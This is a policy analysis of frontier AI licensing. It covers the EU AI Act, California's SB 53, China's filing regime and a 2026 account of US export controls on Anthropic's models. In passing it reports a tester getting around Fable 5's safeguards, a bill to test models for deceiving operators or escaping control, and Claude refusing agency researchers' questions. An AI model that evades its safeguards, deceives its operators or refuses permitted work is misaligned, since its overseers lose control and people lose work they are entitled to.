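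Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the fullest argument for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Its 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They argued that frontier models differ from most products in three ways. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to stop people from misusing a released model, and a model can spread quickly once someone steals or publishes it. Fines come too late for such harm, so a government might need to act before it occurs.

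Anderljung and colleagues proposed to build up to licences in stages. Experts from government, industry and elsewhere would write safety standards, and developers would report to a regulator so that it understood what they were building. The regulator could then rely on voluntary certification, impose fines or require a licence. A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely after showing that it met the standards, much as a drug company must show that its drug works. A development licence would apply before training, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and developers also use models internally. Its conditions might include security against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. They found precedents in special certificates for experimental aircraft and federal registration of people who handle dangerous pathogens.

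They had many reservations about their own proposal. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, where other methods seemed inadequate, and warned that requiring them for the systems of 2023 might burden developers too much. They also expected regulation to strengthen incumbents unless it was designed not to, and suggested subsidies for smaller firms. Most importantly, they admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Aircraft inspectors can test a wing by loading it until it breaks, but in 2023 there was no agreed test for whether a model was safe to release. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell also doubted that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI if governments applied it simplistically.

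### The case against licences

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, answered Altman in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The Commission oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Wheeler had watched broadcasters weaken the public duties attached to their licences while keeping the exclusive rights, and he concluded that licences made incumbents rich and politically powerful.

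One weakness in his comparison is that a radio licence has to exclude somebody because of interference, while an AI licence need not, just as the Food and Drug Administration can approve one company's drug and still approve a rival's. The risk that AI licensing will exclude newcomers depends on whether its conditions are too expensive for them or leave an official free to refuse them.

Wheeler was more persuasive when he argued that developers could evade a licence. His staff once traced a pirate radio station to a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expected "pirate AI" to be just as easy, because anyone could download and modify open-source models. He wanted to keep Altman's agency and standards, drop the licence, and regulate the effects of all AI products instead of only the largest models. His example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the Commission's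 limits on radio interference. But the Commission certifies such devices, which is closer to granting a licence as of right than to requiring no licence.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had made two objections in June 2023, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. The first was that governments could not enforce a licence. Criminals would ignore it, and inspectors would have to monitor data centres ever more closely as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, would cost less than $1 million to train. Their figures, 384 chips for 60 days at $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, give between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so the estimate assumes a cheap supplier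 or a bulk discount. Thousands of companies could afford even the higher figure. They thought that licensing only the most powerful models would delay the problem by a few years at most.

Their second objection was that licensing would concentrate the industry. Thousands of applications would then depend on the same few models and share their security flaws, and the licensed companies would gain influence over what people could say and read. The two objections conflict, since a licence that nobody can enforce will not keep competitors out, but they could both be true if honest firms obeyed the law and criminals did not. England had something like this after 1662, when the Stationers kept their monopoly and complained of secret presses.

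Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a single "super-regulator" would duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies. It preferred mandatory reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about the risks without hiring a large staff. American courts might also limit a licensing law. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the First Amendment may protect some algorithms and outputs without ruling out regulation. It also argues that a licensing statute would have to make clear when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model.

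### A federal test with no pass mark

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a different mechanism in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test any system trained with more than 10^26 calculations for dangers such as deceiving its operators, escaping control or helping a foreign enemy make weapons. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. They could not release a system, even as open source, until they complied. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

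The bill set no safety standard. A developer could immediately release a model that had failed every test, provided that the developer had taken part and supplied what the department asked for. The department therefore had no formal power to refuse a release, but it might have delayed one by asking for more material, because the bill did not define "participate" and set no deadline for the tests. The House of Commons had complained in 1695 that book inspectors had much the same freedom.

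The sponsors meant the programme to collect evidence for a later decision. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress recommendations for permanent rules, which could include licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026, according to its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Senator Blackburn's office also put a programme of the same name into a larger draft.

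### The statutes and the five questions

Neither the European Union nor the American states adopted licences for general-purpose models. China did, under another name.

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | China's filing regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class or named firm | Class, but officials can add models to the stricter tier | Class | Class |
| Published criteria | Yes, partly in broad terms | Yes, but developers write much of the detail | Numerical tests and broad political terms |
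| Right to approval | No approval needed | No approval needed | No |
| Before or after | Duties from release or earlier, enforcement after | Publication by release, enforcement after | Before |
| Independent review | Yes, by the EU's courts | Yes, by state courts | Very little |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans some uses of AI, imposes extra duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models placed on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. It covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, images or video.

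Every provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give useful information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

The Act presumes such a risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A fixed number is easy to apply but may catch the wrong models, so the Act adds some discretion. The Commission can designate a model trained with less computation if it judges the model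 equally capable, and a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it is an exception.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider can release a model without the European Commission's consent. Companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, send the Commission a report on each model with systemic risk, normally before its release, but the report does not need the Commission's approval. Meta refused to sign the code, and a company that refuses must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

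Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the chapter. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Officials who can recall a model have discretion after its release, as the US Commerce Department had when it used an export-control order against Anthropic's released models in June 2026. The Act requires a recall to be "necessary and appropriate", which leaves officials much room for judgement, but a provider knows in advance which duties it has to meet.

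### California's veto and its second attempt

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, in 2024. Its thresholds were a cost of $100 million and 10^26 calculations in training (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down completely (Digital Trends, *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). Developers would also have submitted safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models, but developers would not have needed a licence from it.

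Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that rules for only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards to large systems even for basic tasks. But he rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked for a law based on evidence. He then convened a group of experts to design a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

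Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature partly addressed his complaint about small models by acknowledging that they may become dangerous and need another law. SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions before training. The main change in SB 53 is that it mostly requires them to publish their precautions and keep to them.

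Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not punish employees for reporting certain dangers.

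Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. They must summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

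Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reporting with the EU's rule that developers disclose similar information to regulators. Outside researchers can check a published report, and no official has to approve it first. The EU also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which narrows the difference slightly.

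The weakness of SB 53 is that each developer writes its own standard, and the law sets no minimum level of safety. Suppose a company's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that can give expert help with a biological weapon. If the company skips the test for this ability, the attorney general can seek a penalty. If it raises the threshold so that fewer models need the safeguards, it breaks no law as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Public embarrassment may deter a company from doing this.

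The maximum penalty is also small. Amendments cut it from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The lower figure is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company required to publish a framework.

Older general laws kept small founders out of banking by requiring minimum capital. SB 53 avoids this problem by sparing developers with revenue below $500 million most of its requirements. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish a framework.

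### New York and Illinois

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have set a minimum level of safety without requiring developers to get a licence, and courts would have decided what was unreasonable, as they do in negligence cases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after securing changes that removed the ban and brought the rest close to California's SB 53.

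The act applies from 1 January 2027. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish their safety protocols and report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Illinois has also taken up the subject in SB 315.

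### China's filing regime

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company only researches or uses internally. A service capable of shaping public opinion or mobilising people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials treat most public chatbots this way. A filing sounds like a notice that a company posts on its way to market, but the company must wait for the regulator to accept it:

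1. The company tests its training data and its model's answers, or hires somebody to do so.
2. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, with its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents, try out the model and pass the case to the national regulator.
4. If the national regulator agrees, it gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list.

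A company that builds an application on somebody else's approved model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical thresholds for parts of the test in February 2024, in a document that became the basis of a national standard the following year. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and breach of copyright. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse at most 5 per cent of a separate set of harmless questions, which discourages companies from blocking every mention of politics.

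Someone still has to decide which answers are acceptable. The Measures require content to uphold "core socialist values", which is even vaguer than the ban on "offensive" books in England's Licensing Act. The Measures set no deadline for deciding on approval, and a company that passes the numerical tests has no right to it. A refused company could in theory go to court, but the Communist Party controls both the courts and the regulator.

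The regime has delayed releases without closing the market. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval. Some of that wait was because the rules were unfinished. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou was quoted in the *Financial Times* as saying that the company had failed on its first attempt and that officials did not make clear why. By the employee's account, the company asked its competitors what to change, guessed, and passed on the second attempt, after months. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025.

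Those totals make it unlikely that the regulator reserves approval for a few favourites, and the first group included young companies such as Zhipu and Baichuan as well as Baidu. But the regulator does not publish its refusals or how long each applicant waited, so outsiders cannot tell whether well-connected companies were approved faster. Foreign developers face another obstacle because, under the 2024 document, companies that build on another firm's model must use one that the regulator has already accepted.

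## How the US government came to control model releases in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models after a letter from the Commerce Department, and OpenAI limited the launch of one of its own because federal officials asked it to. Chinese law requires a company to wait for the regulator's acceptance before it opens a chatbot to the public, but no American statute requires anything similar for a frontier model. The American officials relied instead on an export law that Congress had passed for other purposes, and on the companies' knowledge that the government was already punishing Anthropic over a military contract.

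### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Over the winter, Anthropic and the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. On 3 March, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials normally apply that label to firms tied to foreign adversaries. The label lets the department keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, including the work of contractors and subcontractors.

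Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, gave its reasons on television in November. He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the department's suppliers develop weapons, so a tool they may not use for that work is a risk. An army may reasonably worry about software that might not carry out an instruction. But the department could have bought from another company without restricting what its contractors used. It also kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes, so either officials did not think the danger was urgent or they could not replace the model quickly.

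Anthropic sued in two courts and won in one. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that it violated the First Amendment because officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company. That designation was made under a statute on the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system, while the second was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the same risk from "any person". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the government did not need to show any hostile motive (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)).

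According to Steptoe, the majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority accepted that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. It also excused the department for skipping the notice that the act requires. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since dealt with the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use. Judge Henderson dissented, reading the act to require malicious intent.

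The ruling gives the department a way to punish any American supplier whose conditions it dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) expresses this concern more mildly. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question of wide importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major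 cases since 2018.

### Mythos and an order that disclaimed licensing

In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company judged it too dangerous for general release and shared it with the government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar, suggested that Anthropic had raised false alarms about safety before. A few weeks later he said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for making it widely available. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment".

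On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" that would stifle innovation. The order directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers could let officials examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), which the policy writer Dean Ball quotes in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, nothing in that section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

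The disclaimer covered only the section that contained it, though developers could easily read it as a promise that they would not need permission. The section created no power to require licences, but it did not limit agencies' existing powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

### The letter of 12 June

In early June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newest model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic had given the government a preview, according to Mondaq (2026), but an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Within days, someone outside the government, reportedly Amazon, found a way around some of the safeguards, and officials learned of it.

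At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbidding it to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an individual licence from his department. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic made the order public, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

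### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick's authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes regulations on which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. It usually publishes lists that apply to every exporter, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

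An export can take place entirely within the United States. If an engineer from Toronto works in Chicago on a temporary visa and her employer shows her controlled source code, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada, which lawyers call a deemed export. The letter of 12 June covered people in her position as well as users abroad, while citizens and permanent residents in the same office could lawfully go on using both models.

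Anthropic, however, did not know its users' nationality and had no reliable way to tell the two engineers apart, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours. It later changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, presumably so that it could obey such an order more selectively. The restriction also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that controls of this kind could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

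Transformer argues that officials wanted the models off the market entirely and knew that a ban on foreigners would achieve this. The letter does not prove it, but officials had earlier asked Anthropic to pause the release altogether, which is hard to explain if the government was worried only about foreigners.

### Whether using a model exports it

When the Canadian engineer uses Fable 5, she sends a question to Anthropic's computers and receives an answer. She never sees the model's weights, which are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is a "release" of technology, which the deemed-export rule requires. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. It has also traditionally treated cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines, as a service outside the export rules.

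Commerce could answer that enough questions will eventually reveal what a model can do. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of prompts and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this. The essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, with difficulty, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. That is a good legal argument, but it is weaker if distilling a model is much easier than reconstructing a program.

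Rozenshtein considers a different theory, that a model's answers might contain "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer about building tools for cyberattacks might be an example. This would justify a ban on some answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. In any case, the letter required a licence for the models and did not mention individual answers.

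The regulation that Commerce cited fits poorly too. It concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter also applied to Canadians and Germans, and identified no military-intelligence use. Commerce also cited a part of the statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems closer to the letter's purpose. But in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and its members would have had less reason to do so if they thought the law already covered it.

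So Commerce had an arguable case but might well have lost. No court ruled on it while the order was in force. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again to say that, after "significant progress" in talks, he had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners. The organisations listed in an annex, and their foreign employees, could now use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5, the version for the general public, stayed under the restrictions.

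The letter also said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but it didn't elaborate, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic agreed to submit future models for approval. Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

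On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models, and said it would begin restoring access the next day (Willison (2026)). The restrictions had lasted eighteen days, far less than the six years World Airways waited for an answer about its New York route. But the airline had never begun flying that route, whereas Anthropic's customers were already using Fable 5 when they lost access to it.

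### OpenAI's limited launch

Also on 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but said that, at the government's request, it would offer a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI was working with officials to make the model generally available as fast as possible. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

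OpenAI's public account describes a request and mentions no order, which makes GPT-5.6 better evidence of de facto licensing than the letter to Anthropic. Commerce had cited a statute on 12 June and demanded a licence, whereas OpenAI delayed a product it was eager to sell and waited for officials to approve its release.

OpenAI agreed just after seeing the government force a competitor's models offline, though it may have had other reasons, such as concern about security or its contract with the Department of War. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic now works as an implicit threat to every developer. When the June order came out, Ball concluded that it created a de facto licensing regime, and after 12 June he advised everyone at the frontier to assume they need "an explicit green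 light".

### The security case and its critics

The government had reason to worry, because a model that finds software flaws quickly can help attackers before defenders have had time to repair their systems. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. The controls ended in less than three weeks. An agency that consulted the public first, as regulators usually do, could not have acted before the weakness spread.

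Sacks gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that this could make a cyber weapon usable. He also said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. If the partner was Amazon, the warning should be taken seriously, because Amazon had little to gain from exaggerating as a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power.

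Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down, said the tester had found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor flaws. It said the government already knew of those flaws and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. Neither account can be checked without the test results. Ball, who tried to analyse the dispute at the time, complained that he had to work from two hostile parties' versions of events because he had no text.

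They agreed that the government should sometimes be able to stop a release. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block models that third-party assessment showed to be unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

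The main objections concern how the government used its power. An essay for the libertarian Cato Institute criticizes the order on four rule-of-law grounds. The government did not announce the order. Anthropic could not have foreseen it, since officials had just promised a voluntary system. The government's legal authority to issue it was doubtful. The government should also treat like cases alike, so if cyber capability was the reason, other developers with similar models should have received letters too.

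The last objection is the most damaging because it concerns the government's motive. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks's earlier praise for GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence than it seems, because he was comparing it with the April preview, not Fable 5. Officials also partly answered the objection two weeks later, when they asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. But they made that request before the launch, whereas they threatened Anthropic with prosecution and gave it 90 minutes.

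Ball blames both sides. He thinks Anthropic should have been far more careful about releasing a powerful model during a feud with the government, whatever the June order permitted. In his view, officials were also badly placed to judge how serious the weakness was, because they had little time and little technical knowledge, and held a grudge against the company. He contrasts them with the Food and Drug Administration, which must explain in writing what is wrong with a drug, and companies can appeal its refusals. Ball, Rozenshtein, Cato and the Center for American Progress disagree about much else, but all want Congress to replace this improvised system with a statute. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would do so.

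### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but it did not release the document, the tests or the date on which companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A few days earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had listed what was still unclear, including the review process, which models counted as frontier models, and whether the framework was voluntary in practice. The framework, which could have answered these questions, was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

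Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test for cyberattack skills could help people who want those skills. That risk does not explain why the government withheld the definition of a covered model and the steps in the review. Under the old encryption controls, it published the thresholds and classified only the methods.

The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly favour their friends. They could, for example, let one political party's committee use a new model as a "trusted partner" before an election while the other party's committee waited, or delay one company's model while a rival in which the president's family had invested released its own. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would be unable to tell if it had, which is also the problem with the bank charter for World Liberty.

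The five questions used for the ferry show how far these measures are from general law:

| | Supply chain designation | Order of 12 June | GPT-5.6 request | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class or named firm | Named firm | Named firm, two named models | Named firm | A class, with no public definition |
| Published criteria | A broad statutory phrase | None for AI models | None | None |
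| Right to approval | No | No | No | Not known |
| Before or after | After contract talks failed | After release | Before general release | Before release |
| Independent review | Yes, but the appeals court deferred to the department | Possible, but no ruling while it lasted | No order to appeal against | None known |

Like the special act for John Hale, the June order applied to one named party, but it restricted Anthropic rather than granting it a privilege, and it left Anthropic's competitors alone. The order also had no time limit and did not require Commerce to defend it before a judge, two safeguards the Supreme Court has required of film censorship since *Freedman*. The request to OpenAI did less damage but was harder to challenge. Anthropic could have asked a court whether Lutnick had read the statute correctly, whereas OpenAI had only been asked in conversation.

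### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump at the White House. They promised risk assessments, outside reviews and internal checks on their models' behaviour. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it appears to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. On the same day he ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

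As written, the accord is more general than anything the government did in June. Each signatory made the same promises, and none has to ask permission before releasing a model. But the accord binds only the companies that signed it, and it left the export powers and the unpublished framework in place.

On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and has no background in technology. He has rejected a pause in development, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he also thinks consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with many harms from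 AI. That is an argument for general law, enforced after harm occurs, and it seems inconsistent with how the government had treated Fable 5.

The task force has 120 days to review the risks and the existing laws. It has no stated power to enforce the accord, but when it started work in October it told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Anthropic has to discuss its safety record with Emil Michael, one of the task force's four members, whose department it is fighting in court. He was still calling the company a supply chain risk in November, the day after its shares began trading.

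Members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed dates. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The auditors may start work a month before the standards exist. The companies will write those standards themselves, as they do their safety frameworks under California's SB 53. But in California the attorney general can at least seek a penalty from a company that doesn't follow its framework.

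## Federal proposals as of December 2026

A company that ignores the September accord breaks no law, and the accord does not stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter like the one Anthropic received in June. Members of Congress and developers have proposed statutes to address one or both problems. Some would subject large developers to outside checks or let the government stop a dangerous model, while others would require companies to get permission before operating.

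### Registration and audits in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it:

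| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Register; publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an auditor every year |
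| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Submit to a government-licensed evaluator at least every six months |

The bill repeats a weakness of California's SB 53. A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a higher tier, so one that had spent $20 billion but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier. Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If a more efficient training method produced a model as dangerous as those the act covers with 10^25 calculations, only Congress could bring it under the act.

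Registration works much like incorporation under New York's act of 1811. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model until it has filed a statement of its owners, offices and contacts and paid a fee, but the bill gives no official the power to refuse the filing. The penalty for operating without registration is $10,000 a day, a trivial sum for a large developer.

The bill's rules on safety frameworks are stricter than California's. SB 53 lets each developer set its own standard, whereas this bill requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write minimum requirements within 180 days. An auditor then checks each year whether the developer has followed its framework. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on its findings. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts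 as a separate violation, so a month's delay could cost $30 million.

Under the bill, the largest companies must also hire and pay an "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their framework is good enough, meaning whether they have reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. The bill defines this as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Commerce licenses these organisations and can revoke an organisation's licence if, for example, a model it verified turns out to fall short.

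The government would therefore license the evaluators but not the developers. The nearest precedent is the Federal Aviation Administration's practice of delegating checks to manufacturers' employees. The evaluators would be more independent than Boeing's engineers were, but the developer would still choose them, so an evaluator that wants more work would have a reason to please the developer. The bill also protects evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might take the work without that protection, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for a careless evaluation.

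### Emergency orders

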